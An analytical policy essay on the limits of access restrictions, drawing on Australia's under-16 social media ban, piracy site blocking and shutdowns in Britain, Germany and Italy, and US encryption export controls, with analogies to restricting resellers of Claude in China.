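Even if a teenager notices that fewer of her peers use social media, she may have no reason to leave while most of her friends are still there. For *Why Bans Fail* (2026), Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues asked 328 Australians aged 13 to 18 what share of their peers would have to follow the ban before they would follow it themselves. The average answer among 14- and 15-year-olds was 68 percent, but they believed that about 30 percent of their peers were following it.

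The researchers used a threshold model, in which each person acts once enough others have done so. Imagine a school year of 100 students, all under 16:

- 15 will stay off social media whatever the others do.
- 45 will stay off if at least 60 of the 100 do, counting themselves.
- 20 will stay off if at least 61 do, counting themselves.
- 20 will use it regardless.

What happens next depends on how many students the ban gets to leave at the start:

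| Students off social media | Students willing to stay off | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 15 | 12 go back |
| 59 | 15 | 44 go back |
| 60 | 60 | No change |
| 61 | 80 | 19 more leave |
| 80 | 80 | No change |

Adherence is stable at 15 and at 80. If five of the 80 go back to social media for a week, the remaining 75 are enough to get them to quit again. At 60, everyone is content, but adherence is unstable. If one student goes back, the other 44 who wanted at least 60 follow her and only 15 remain. If one more student quits instead, adherence climbs to 80. So if a ban gets 27 students off social media, adherence falls to 15, but with enough enforcement to reach 61, it rises to 80.

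The example is more hopeful than the Australian answers, which implied only one stable level of adherence, at about 15 percent. At almost every higher level, fewer teenagers were willing to adhere than were already adhering. On this model, even if a burst of enforcement had got 70 percent of teenagers off the platforms, the effect would not have lasted unless enforcement also changed what they wanted from their peers or kept them off regardless of their wishes.

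Bursztyn and colleagues estimated that 27 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds were adhering to the ban in March and April, and predicted that the figure was more likely to fall than rise. The revised and retitled paper, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), puts adherence at about 25 percent and reports that it fell to about 5 percent two months later. The model correctly predicted a decline, but it predicted that adherence would settle near 15 percent. The error isn't very surprising, because people often misjudge what they would do in a hypothetical situation.

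Teenagers' accounts also fit the model. The Max Planck Society's *Social media* reports that half of the teenagers in the June survey said they had left at least one platform at first, then gone back when they realized that most others hadn't left. A parent in eSafety's survey described a 14-year-old who gave up Snapchat when the law changed, enjoyed being without it, and returned because the rest of the group was still there or had come back. So the law's starting date led some teenagers to leave together, but too few for them to stay away.

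Leaving social media also didn't improve a teenager's reputation. In the first round of surveys, 44 percent of respondents thought that teenagers who complied with the ban were less popular than those who didn't, and only 5 percent thought they were more popular. Bursztyn and colleagues contrast this with smoking, which groups of friends often gave up together, leaving the remaining smokers at the edge of their social circles. That change took decades of campaigns and higher taxes. Norms around social media could change as slowly, and children who reach 13 without ever having an account may miss being on it less than today's teenagers do.

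Two of the researchers have a financial interest in alternatives to a ban. Leonardo Bursztyn founded and runs NOMO Technologies, which develops digital wellness tools, and Angela Duckworth advises it. Both own shares. They state that the company had no role in the research. The interest matters most for their policy advice, in which they speak well of apps that help teenagers limit their own time. Other surveys also found that most teenagers ignored the ban, so the interest matters less for that finding.

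### Why the surveys give different numbers

The 27 percent is an estimate from comparing age groups, not a count of teenagers who quit, because Bursztyn and colleagues had no survey from before the ban. In the past week, 63.8 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds had used a restricted platform, against 87.1 percent of those aged 16 to 18, whom the ban doesn't cover. The first figure is 73 percent of the second, and they treated the remaining 27 percent as adherence. The estimate depends heavily on the comparison group. Use rises with age, and if they had compared the younger teenagers only with 16-year-olds, 81 percent of whom used the platforms, adherence would have been about 21 percent. With American 14- and 15-year-olds as the comparison group, it would have been 35 percent.

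In a peer-reviewed study published by BMJ Group, researchers surveyed the same 408 adolescents before Australia's social media ban and three months after it began. Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily* reports that daily use hardly changed among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose from 80 to 89 percent among 16-year-olds. If daily use among 14- and 15-year-olds would otherwise have risen as it did among 16-year-olds, the ban's effect on that group was closer to 18 percentage points than nine. This is only a rough indication because the sample was small.

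| Survey | Ages | Measure | Starting point or comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety | 10–15 | Has an account | 52.4% before the ban | 42.1%, March–April 2026 |
| eSafety | 13–15 | Any use in four weeks | 92.4% before the ban | 87.8%, March–April 2026 |
| Psychiatric News | 14–15 | Daily use | 78% before the ban | 69%, three months after |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | 14–15 | Any use in a week | 87.1% at ages 16–18 | 63.8%, March–April 2026 |
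| Max Planck Society | 14–15 | Any use in a week | 64% in March–April 2026 | 92%, June 2026 |

The surveys appear to conflict mostly because they count different things. Fewer 10-year-olds than 15-year-olds have accounts, so eSafety's figure for account holding is low both before and after the ban. Use is much higher than account holding because of YouTube. In eSafety's survey, 74 percent of children had used YouTube in the past four weeks, but only 23 percent had an account with it. A survey that counts any use therefore records some children as ignoring the ban, even though it doesn't apply to use without an account.

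The first figure from Bursztyn and colleagues still looks too low. The BMJ study also measured use over the previous seven days, and more than 85 percent of its respondents under 16 were using restricted platforms three months into the ban, according to Boing Boing's *Australia's social media ban not working, study finds*. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a survey for the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, that found 61 percent of 12- to 15-year-olds still active, but it appears to come from Youth Insight, the company that supplied their own respondents, so it isn't much of an independent check.

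The drop in adherence to 5 or 6 percent may be partly an artifact. If 92 percent use in June meant 6 percent adherence by the same calculation as before, about 98 percent of the older teenagers must have been using the platforms, up from 87 percent in the spring. The ban doesn't apply to them, so it can't explain that rise. Changes in the sample, the questions or the season may have contributed. A different mix of respondents can't fully explain the drop, because adherence also collapsed among the 93 teenagers who answered both times. Adherence was low in the spring and probably lower by June, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

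Other surveys from around that time point to high but not quite universal use. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports on a market research survey, published in June, in which 78 percent of under-16s still had access to restricted platforms. eSafety questioned its families again in June and July, and its larger samples in later rounds should let it compare children who lost their accounts with those who kept them.

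### A message the platforms didn't back up

Most children who still had an account didn't have to get around the ban, because the platforms had not applied it to them. In eSafety's survey, 50.2 percent of these children said that at least one platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, another 18.2 percent said that a platform had checked and got their age wrong, and only 7.4 percent said they had used a VPN. In the terms used for other bans, this is mainly supplier noncompliance and secondarily circumvention.

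Some children counted as circumventing the ban may have done nothing new when it began in December 2025. More than a third of the children with accounts said their profile gave their age as 16 or over, which eSafety counts as a way around the rule. But many of them could have entered a false birthdate years earlier to meet the old minimum age of 13. A platform that relied on those birthdates would have had no reason to check these children's ages again, although eSafety had told companies that a self-declared age was not enough.

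Low adherence is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the ban's signal is ineffective. Parliament has told a 14-year-old that she is too young for Instagram, but Instagram, by leaving her account open, has suggested that nobody is serious about that. Her decision to stay shows that Parliament's message wasn't enough on its own, but not what she would have done if the platforms had closed most of her friends' accounts in the same week.

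The results for individual platforms partly test whether Parliament's message led children to give up their accounts. The message was the same for every platform, so if it had caused the decline, accounts should have fallen about equally on all of them. They fell by 30 percent on YouTube, 23 percent on TikTok and 19 percent on Snapchat, while the falls on Instagram and Facebook were too small to be statistically significant. Differences in how hard each company tried could explain this, as could differences in what a child loses without an account, because YouTube works quite well without one and Snapchat doesn't.

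iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reported that the Australian government defended the ban by comparing it to a minimum drinking age. The comparison is fair in that people don't usually call for the repeal of drinking ages because some teenagers drink. But a drinking age depends on shops and bars refusing to serve children, and in the first months of the social media ban many platforms were still serving them.

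Officials have since turned their attention to the platforms. eSafety opened investigations in March 2026. A bill in June proposed letting the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*), and a Senate committee backed it in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). By October the maximum penalty had risen to A$109.2 million and the regulator could question current and former employees, according to *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (InternetUA, 2026). On October 20 the communications minister said that the regulator was preparing a Federal Court case over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube but had not yet filed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). News of a separate class action accusing Meta of harming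 children came two days later (de Guzman, 2026, *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children*).

If these cases push the platforms to check ages properly, Australia will provide a better test of whether a signal works when suppliers support it. But the effect of the signal will be harder to separate from the effect of enforcement, because teenagers who leave will have both received the signal and lost their accounts. The most useful evidence would then be the beliefs of children who never had an account, since enforcement takes nothing away from them.

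### Firms that want to be seen obeying

A company can gain standing with customers, investors and regulators by obeying a rule, whereas teenagers lose standing with their friends by obeying Australia's social media ban for under-16s. Meta announced in August that it had removed access to more than 750,000 Australian accounts it judged to belong to under-16s. A bank that stops handling payments for a reseller of Claude can likewise tell its auditors. Many firms will therefore need less compliance from their rivals before they obey an AI restriction than teenagers need from their friends before they obey the ban.

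Firms do still watch each other. Meta complained that platforms were "not taking a consistent approach" to removing teenagers, and a platform that removes them may well lose them to one that doesn't. The threshold model therefore applies to firms too, but a regulator can do more about it. For example, a few cloud companies might each be willing to turn away military customers only once enough of their rivals did. A government can call them all in, set a common date and check each one afterwards, which it can't do with every 14-year-old in the country.

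The Australian case also shows that a firm can look obedient without being very effective. Meta removed 750,000 accounts, but 38 percent of the children who still had Instagram accounts in the spring said that Instagram hadn't asked them to verify their age. The number of accounts a company closes is weak evidence of how many it should have closed, and this applies equally to the millions of accounts that Anthropic closes. A government that relies on a firm's wish to look good should therefore measure how many excluded customers still get through, for example by having testers pose as them.

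Reputation can influence a firm only if other people can see whether it obeys a restriction and care whether it does. Disclosure can make a firm's conduct more visible, and some people have proposed that American firms disclose their use of Chinese AI models. Whether people care depends on the audience. *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans* (2026), a study of Brazil's 2024 ban on the platform X, found that responses differed sharply between political camps, even within one country. An American cloud company may win approval at home for refusing customers linked to the Chinese military. ByteDance is unlikely to win approval in Beijing for respecting Anthropic's terms, and if it uses Claude through an overseas subsidiary, few people outside the company will know.

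## Whether piracy enforcement moves people to lawful services

Licensing depends on people leaving an illegal supplier for a lawful one. Film and music piracy offers good evidence on whether enforcement causes that switch, because a lawful version usually exists and researchers can count visits to both lawful and pirate sites. Someone who loses access to a pirate site can subscribe to Netflix, find another pirate site, reach the old one through a VPN, or give up.

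### Three rounds of blocking in Britain

In May 2012 Britain's largest internet providers began blocking The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular pirate site, on a court's orders. They blocked 19 more video sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The six providers under these orders had about 98 percent of the market. The films stayed online, and people could still find them on other sites, on copies of the blocked sites at new addresses, or through a VPN.

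In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) measured what people did after piracy sites were blocked. They used data from a company that pays people to let it track their browsing on their computers. For 2014 they had individual records for 24,620 people. For the two earlier rounds of blocking, the company released only averages for ten groups of users, sorted by how often they had visited the blocked sites.

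The blocks covered nearly the whole country, so the researchers had no unblocked region to use as a comparison. They compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users instead. Someone who had visited those sites 50 times a month lost a lot, and someone who had never visited them lost nothing, but both saw the same Netflix advertisements and lived through the same winter. If heavy users changed their habits more than light users did, the block is the likeliest reason. In simplified form, the model for 2014 was:

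log(expected visits) = the person's usual level + the general change after the block + *β* × the person's earlier monthly visits to the blocked sites

The last term applies only after the block. For paid subscription sites, *β* was 0.0104, so each extra monthly visit to the blocked sites beforehand meant about 1 percent more use of paid sites afterwards. By this formula, someone who had visited the blocked sites 20 times a month would use paid sites about 23 percent more than if the block hadn't affected her. The average increase was 7 percent among all users of the blocked sites, and 12 percent among those the company had tracked for all seven months.

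| Sites blocked | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to VPN sites | Visits to paid subscription sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2012) | Rose at torrent sites | Rose | No lasting change |
| 19 (2013) | Fell at cyberlockers, but not at torrent sites | Rose | Up 8% |
| 53 (2014) | Fell | No clear change | Up 7% to 12% |

(Torrent sites help people download files from one another. Cyberlockers are online stores where people upload files for others to download.)

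The percentage increases for paid sites start from a low base. The 2014 block led the average affected person to make 0.16 to 0.25 extra visits a month to these sites, or about one every four to six months. Among affected people who hadn't been using a paid service, the chance of starting rose by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Danaher and colleagues estimate that this amounted to 44,000 to 60,000 extra subscribers across Great Britain, or 2.3 to 3.1 percent of the number that Netflix alone gained in the UK between 2014 and 2015.

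The 2013 increase is estimated from only ten groups, and under a stricter statistical test it was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level. In 2014 heavy users were already cutting back on other pirate sites before the block, so the researchers do not estimate the size of the further fall. They followed people for only three months after each round, which is too short to show whether pirates eventually found new sites they trusted.

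The 2012 block of The Pirate Bay may have reduced piracy more than its reputation suggests. The heaviest users' monthly visits to the site fell from 231 to 12, while their visits to other torrent sites rose only from 80 to 103. Total piracy could have fallen less than visits did, because a visit isn't a download and the records may have missed some copies of the site at new addresses. Either way, the block didn't produce a lasting rise in the use of paid services.

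The study was part of a Carnegie Mellon University initiative that receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, whose industry has an interest in these findings. Brett Danaher also regularly consults for entertainment companies. The researchers say that nobody outside the team had oversight or editorial control, and they published the unwelcome result from 2012 alongside the other two.

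### Why blocking many sites did more

Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to search and learning costs. A pirate who loses one site probably knows another. If she loses 19 or 53 at once, she has to find a site she has never used, learn how it works, and risk downloading malware, which makes a paid service that is easy to find and safe to use more attractive.

Another possible explanation is that a large block frightens people by suggesting that the authorities have become serious about piracy. The researchers used the 2013 results to choose between these explanations. If people were frightened, they should have avoided every kind of pirate site, but visits fell only at cyberlockers. Many of the blocked sites were link sites, which help people find films stored in cyberlockers but not torrents. This pattern fits the loss of a convenient index better than fear.

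This inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin because use of the remaining torrent sites was already changing before the block. An experiment cited by Danaher and colleagues gives firmer support to the explanation that people turn to lawful services when pirated copies are harder to find. When researchers moved pirate links lower in search results for particular films, people watched more of those films lawfully, even though nobody had blocked access or punished anyone.

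However, the rounds differed in more than the number of blocked sites. Netflix launched in the UK in January 2012, four months before the Pirate Bay block, and paid streaming was much more common by late 2013. Comparing heavy and light users accounts for general trends within each round but not for differences between rounds. Blocking 19 sites in 2012 might have moved few people to paid services because there were fewer paid options then.

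Closing AI resellers one at a time may achieve little. When Pornhub closed under American age-check laws, XVideos stayed open, so viewers had an easy alternative. Similarly, an engineer in Beijing who loses her reseller can go to another in the same building. If Anthropic closed most of the large resellers in the same week, she would have to decide whether to trust a stranger with her money and code.

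### Two shutdowns with different results

Shutting a site down is more drastic than blocking it, but pirates can replace a closed site too. Kino.to was Germany's dominant site for pirated video, with 79 percent of the market, until the authorities shut it down in a raid in June 2011. In *Catch Me if You Can*, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) followed the browsing of 5,000 people in Germany and 5,000 in each of France, Italy and the UK throughout that year. After the raid, Germans' visits to pirate sites fell by only 4.5 percent relative to visits in the other countries. The researchers found little sign that Germans turned to lawful video services, cinema websites or DVDs instead.

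After a raid closed kino.to, its former users cut their piracy by about 27 percent. If 79 percent of their piracy had been on kino.to, they shifted roughly two-thirds of that use to other pirate sites. Many went to movie2k.to, an existing rival, or kinoX.to, a new site. Over the next six months, each of those two had about a third of the market, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. The raid had closed a site with four-fifths of the market, but a second raid on a single site could have removed only about a third.

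News of the raid also attracted new pirates. People who had never used kino.to but clicked on an article about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35 percent. The increase came largely from readers of articles that named other pirate sites or suggested that viewers would face no legal consequences, so the information probably mattered, although these readers may already have been curious about piracy. A government that announces a crackdown on AI resellers could similarly teach people that resellers exist.

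The closure of Megaupload in 2012 affected sales more than the closure of kino.to did. Megaupload was a cyberlocker that hosted more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated files, while kino.to had only linked to files on other companies' servers. When Megaupload closed, its files disappeared and links to them stopped working. Anyone who wanted to replace it had to upload an enormous collection again. Two of its competitors, Filesonic and Fileserve, soon stopped letting people download files that someone else had uploaded, which made them useless for piracy.

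Danaher and Michael Smith, also of the British team, had found earlier that the closure raised Hollywood's digital film revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 percent. Two of the kino.to researchers, working with a separate group, found that cinema revenue rose for large films but fell for small ones. Aguiar and colleagues think the small films suffered because pirates had been recommending them. So the closure helped the largest studios but may have hurt some of the filmmakers whom copyright is also supposed to protect.

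### Warnings to individual pirates

France's HADOPI law, named after the agency that enforced it, tried to deter individual pirates. The agency warned people when it detected illegal file-sharing on their connections, and those who persisted risked losing internet access. Danaher, Smith and two colleagues estimated that the law raised digital music sales by about 25 percent.

Researchers disagree about how long such gains last and how far they extend. Aguiar and colleagues report that the increases in music sales after new laws in France and Sweden faded within about six months. In Sweden, where a 2009 law made it easier to take file-sharers to court, sales rose 36 percent and then returned to normal once enforcement became lax. A study of warning systems in six countries found no increase in cinema revenue. This finding and the French result could both be right, because a song bought online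 is a much closer replacement for a pirated song than a cinema ticket is for a pirated film.

Critics consider HADOPI a failure. In a 2026 post on the technology blog Techdirt, Glyn Moody says it was expensive for taxpayers and never achieved any of its aims. "Never" is too strong given the estimated increase in music sales, but even a real increase doesn't show that the law was worth its cost. Danaher and colleagues acknowledge that action against individual users is costly and often unpopular, and say this is why governments turned to blocking sites.

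### Enforcement or a better offer

In the months after Britain's 2014 block, people who had never used the blocked sites increased their visits to paid streaming services by about 14 percent, by the study's estimates. That increase is at least as large as the 7 to 12 percent that the block added among pirates. Some of it may be seasonal, since people watch more in winter, but it suggests that most of the growth in lawful viewing was unrelated to enforcement.

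Better lawful services can also reduce piracy without blocking. Aguiar and colleagues suspect that more Germans would have left piracy after the kino.to raid if lawful films had been cheaper and easier to get. They cite research by Luis Aguiar and the economist Joel Waldfogel, who found that the music service Spotify displaced piracy, but also some paid downloads.

Enforcement and better lawful services may work only in combination. Suppose piracy is worth £5 a month more to a viewer than her best lawful option, and the trouble of finding pirated films offsets £1 of that. A block raises the offset to £4, but she still pirates because £4 is less than £5. Then a good streaming service arrives, and piracy is worth only £3 more than the lawful option. Without the block she would keep pirating, because £3 is more than £1, but with it she subscribes. In Becker's terms, the block raises *c* and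 the new service lowers *v*. This would explain why the kino.to raid in 2011 and the Pirate Bay block in 2012 moved few people to lawful services, while later British blocks moved more.

Danaher and colleagues measured the effect of blocking when the industry that wants the block also sells a lawful alternative, but Anthropic's restriction on China leaves the engineer no lawful service to move to. If Anthropic makes resellers harder to use without offering her a license, she is more likely to download Kimi or pay a Chinese company to run it for her.

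The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports that estimated losses from pirated films and series in Italy fell from €550 million in 2023 to €530 million in 2024 and €450 million in 2025, and that the number of lost viewings fell 7 percent in the last year. Film fans often complain that they now need several subscriptions to watch what one used to cover, but these figures don't show this driving them back to piracy. Losses from pirated live sport, however, rose 47 percent in two years, to €419 million.

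Much of that 47 percent comes from a higher estimated loss per viewing rather than more piracy. Lost sports viewings rose by only 14 percent over the same two years, so the estimate per viewing must have risen by nearly 30 percent, perhaps because lawful sport became more expensive. The share of adults who pirate live sport fell from 15 to 14 percent, according to CinemaItaliano.info's *Pirateria audiovisiva*. Ipsos Doxa's *La pirateria audiovisiva in Italia* (2026) discloses that the audiovisual industry's anti-piracy federation commissioned the survey behind these figures. The federation has reasons to emphasize large losses, but also to show that enforcement is working.

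### What fast blocking breaks

Live sport is difficult to protect because a pirated stream of a football match loses most of its value when the match ends, so a court order that takes a month comes too late to help. In February 2024 Italy started using Piracy Shield, a platform where copyright owners report internet addresses and domain names. Internet providers must block each one within 30 minutes of the report. The communications regulator, AGCOM, runs the platform, but neither it nor the providers check a report before the block takes effect.

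Within the first month, a mistaken block on one Cloudflare IP address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. In October 2024 a copyright owner reported a Google domain by mistake, and Italians lost access to Google Drive for several hours. Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues looked for lesser-known cases in *90th Minute*. AGCOM doesn't publish its list of blocks, so they used a leaked copy with about 10,900 IP addresses and 42,700 domain names, and checked it against websites that show whether an address or domain is blocked.

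Researchers found 510 working websites that had nothing to do with streaming and that Piracy Shield was wholly or partly blocking in June 2025. These included the sites of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery. Blocks on 131 addresses affected all but two of the sites. Some sites shared an address with a piracy service, as happened to bystanders when Russia first tried to block Telegram. Hosting companies also reassign addresses when a pirate leaves, so a block can affect someone who rented the address months later. The affected sites stayed on the blocklist for about 320 days on average. The true number of affected sites is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't classify another 804 sites and looked at only part of the internet.

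Since late 2024, the owner of a blocked site has been able to ask AGCOM to lift the block. But the owner has to know about the block first, and AGCOM doesn't publish a list of blocked sites. For example, a Portuguese hosting company noticed only that it had lost email contact with Italian customers. It asked for a new address without learning why the old one had failed.

Sommese and colleagues had historical records for 6,630 of the blocked domain names, and 4,039 of those later pointed to at least one address that wasn't on the blocklist. This suggests that pirates evaded the blocks, although some of the names may have changed hands. The researchers didn't measure viewing, so they can't say how many Italians stopped watching pirated football. TorrentFreak's *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite ‘Piracy Shield’ Blocking Efforts* described the early effect on piracy rates as limited.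 In the industry survey, 77 percent of people who still pirated live sport called Piracy Shield useful.

Much of the harm to bystanders is avoidable. Sommese and colleagues recommend that AGCOM stop blocking internet addresses, limit domain blocks to the length of the match, tell affected owners immediately and publish the list of blocks. French blocks had time limits and an official check, and the researchers think the time limits are probably why France had fewer complaints. They also note that about three-quarters of the blocked addresses were in the European Union, where copyright owners could pursue the pirates in court.

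Italy extended its Piracy Shield blocking platform to live broadcasts of films and series in 2025. By October 2026, the total had passed 121,000 domain blocks and 20,000 address blocks, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026). Elisa Giomi, the only AGCOM commissioner who voted against the platform, has publicly challenged the official statistics, according to Vitale's *Piracy Shield, la commissaria AGCOM smonta i numeri* (2026).

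### How far intermediaries have to help

A 2024 amendment extended the Italian duty to VPN companies and to services that look up internet addresses, wherever they are based. Few foreign companies seem to have complied. AGCOM fined Cloudflare €14.25 million for refusing to block what copyright owners had reported, and a court in Rome upheld the fine in mid-2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine*, 2026). Cloudflare said it would appeal again (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Piracy Shield*). The company argues in *Standing up for the open Internet* that the system violates European Union law, and notes that the European Commission criticized the system's lack of oversight in June 2025. Cloudflare has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the 40,000 websites show that its objection isn't only about money.

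American law now requires much less of intermediaries. Record companies sued the internet provider Cox in 2018 because it had kept serving customers they had repeatedly reported for downloading music illegally. A jury awarded them $1 billion. On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that result in *Cox v. Sony*. As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains, even a company that knows some customers will break the law is now liable for contributing to their infringement only if it encouraged them to infringe or offered a service tailored to infringement.

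Two of the nine justices agreed that Cox should win but objected to the breadth of the rule. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that internet providers no longer face a realistic chance of this kind of liability. They therefore have little reason to follow a 1998 law that protects companies from such lawsuits if, among other things, they cut off customers who repeatedly infringe. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, the law professors Cotropia and Gibson (2026) argue that the majority misdescribes earlier cases and distorts the ordinary meaning of "intent".

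The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to also protect AI companies, for example when a customer uses a model to produce material that infringes a copyright. The decision doesn't excuse companies from duties under other laws, such as export controls. But the majority observed that when Congress wants to make one party liable for what another does, it usually says so expressly. Lawmakers who want cloud companies to refuse service to certain AI users would be wise to write that duty into a statute, along with a quick way for wrongly excluded customers to regain access.

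## What encryption export controls delayed and what they cost

Lessig's main example of a rule that companies obeyed even though people could get around it was the American control on exports of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Opponents of AI export controls cite the same rule as a failure. Matthew Eitel reported in a late-2024 article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that one research group had called the encryption rule a cautionary tale for controls on open-source AI. There is evidence for both views. By the early 1990s a determined person with an internet connection could get strong encryption for free, but American companies couldn't freely build it into the software they sold abroad until 2000.

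### A munition that fits in a book

After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption equipment were governments, and the United States classed it as a munition. Exporters needed the State Department's approval for each sale and had to name the customer. The Commerce Department ran a less strict system for civilian goods with military uses, such as airliners. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study requested by Congress, the law required Commerce to consider whether buyers could get the same product from another country. The State Department could ignore this and refuse a license even if the buyer would then do so.

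In the 1970s academics developed public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to bring such research under government control. The National Research Council recounts that an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers could violate export law. The university's lawyers looked into it and the talk went ahead. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that the government soon realized it couldn't control research but could still control what companies sold. Whitfield Diffie, who co-invented public-key cryptography, and Susan Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in looser rules.

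In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, an encryption software company, that products using two of its encryption methods would get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, or about 310 trillion trillion times as many.

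In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a 40-bit key in eight days by trying one key after another on a single $83,000 computer. It tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,750 years |
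| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.3 × 10^25 years |

A computer a million times faster could try every 56-bit key in about a day but would still need 13 billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Diffie and Landau point out that even weak encryption would have troubled the NSA if enough people had used it, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. But if few people encrypt their messages, the encrypted ones stand out.

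At about the same time, Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, wrote an email security program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the rules allowed. It soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government didn't challenge it. In 1994 officials had ruled that a textbook containing complete encryption programs could leave the country freely, but that the same programs on a disk needed a license.

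Companies also had legal ways around the rules. An American company could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would then add its own. The meaning of "export" was also unclear. A 1994 letter from the State Department seemed to accept that someone could post encryption software online if the folder's name changed every few minutes and a notice said the software was only for the United States and Canada.

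### The retreat from 1996 to 2000

Late in 1996 the Clinton administration transferred most encryption exports to the Commerce Department. The licensing staff moved there from the State Department, and many people expected little to change. For the next two years companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way to retrieve a user's key so that the authorities could read the messages. The government dropped that requirement in September 1998, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys. The larger change came more than three years after the transfer, although Eitel dates the loosening of the controls to 1996.

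The courts were meanwhile considering whether the controls were constitutional. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had sued in February 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program electronically without a license. In April 1996 a federal judge treated source code as speech under the First Amendment. An appeals court also ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place, because the government changed its rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the controls violated free speech.

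The administration also faced pressure from Congress. Diffie and Landau say that a bill to loosen the controls passed five House committees in 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* adds that two of those committees, Armed Services and Intelligence, had approved much more restrictive versions. Before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, announced that the administration would change the rules itself. This allowed the administration to avoid a statute that would have limited its discretion.

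The new rules took effect on January 14, 2000, and made key length much less important. Companies could export "retail" products, meaning those they sold widely and didn't tailor to each user, after a single review that was supposed to take 30 days. They could sell many other products to foreign businesses but not to foreign governments. Anyone who put open-source encryption code online had to tell the Commerce Department. That June the European Union announced an end to controls on exports among its members and close partners, and the United States made a similar change in July.

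Diffie and Landau attribute the retreat partly to growing demand for secure internet commerce and to open-source software, which was written by loose groups of programmers in many countries and so had no single manufacturer for the government to regulate. The military also wanted to buy cheaper commercial software, which would include strong encryption only if companies could export it. A few weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but he found no support and dropped the idea.

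### What companies still have to report

Companies now export most encryption under License Exception ENC, a standing permission for products that would otherwise need individual licenses. Its conditions depend on the product:

| Product | What the exporter has to do |
|---|---|
| Products outside the stricter categories | Classify the product itself and report once a year, or ask the government to classify it |
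| Network infrastructure, source code that isn't public, products customized for governments | Submit a 30-day classification request and report sales twice a year |

The stricter conditions come from *License Exception ENC*, guidance issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. They cover equipment that protects national communications systems, the NSA's main targets.

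The government has continued to relax the conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) eased them for products "of lesser national security concern". *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021), from the American law firm Sidley, reports that the government removed some notification and reporting duties for mass-market products and products that use public, standard source code.

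The National Research Council identified two purposes of the old controls: to delay the spread of strong encryption, and to let the government monitor and influence what companies were developing. The license exception gave up most of the first purpose but kept part of the second. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 742*, as it stood in August 2026, companies also send their annual reports to a coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. A government that dropped an AI restriction could similarly keep requiring companies to report.

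### What foreign buyers could get elsewhere

Critics of the controls relied heavily on counts of foreign products. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, including American ones. Earlier in the count, it had reported 450 foreign products to the National Research Council. But the company worked mainly from brochures and had obtained physical copies of fewer than 10 percent of the products.

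When the National Research Council read some of the foreign brochures, it found serious weaknesses. One British product accepted a key of a single character. A Danish product used a method designed for 56-bit keys but had users type eight characters. If they chose only lowercase letters, there were 26^8 possible keys (about 209 billion), fewer than a 40-bit key allows. The council had no reason to think American security products were better on average. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography had opened "protected" files from four of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

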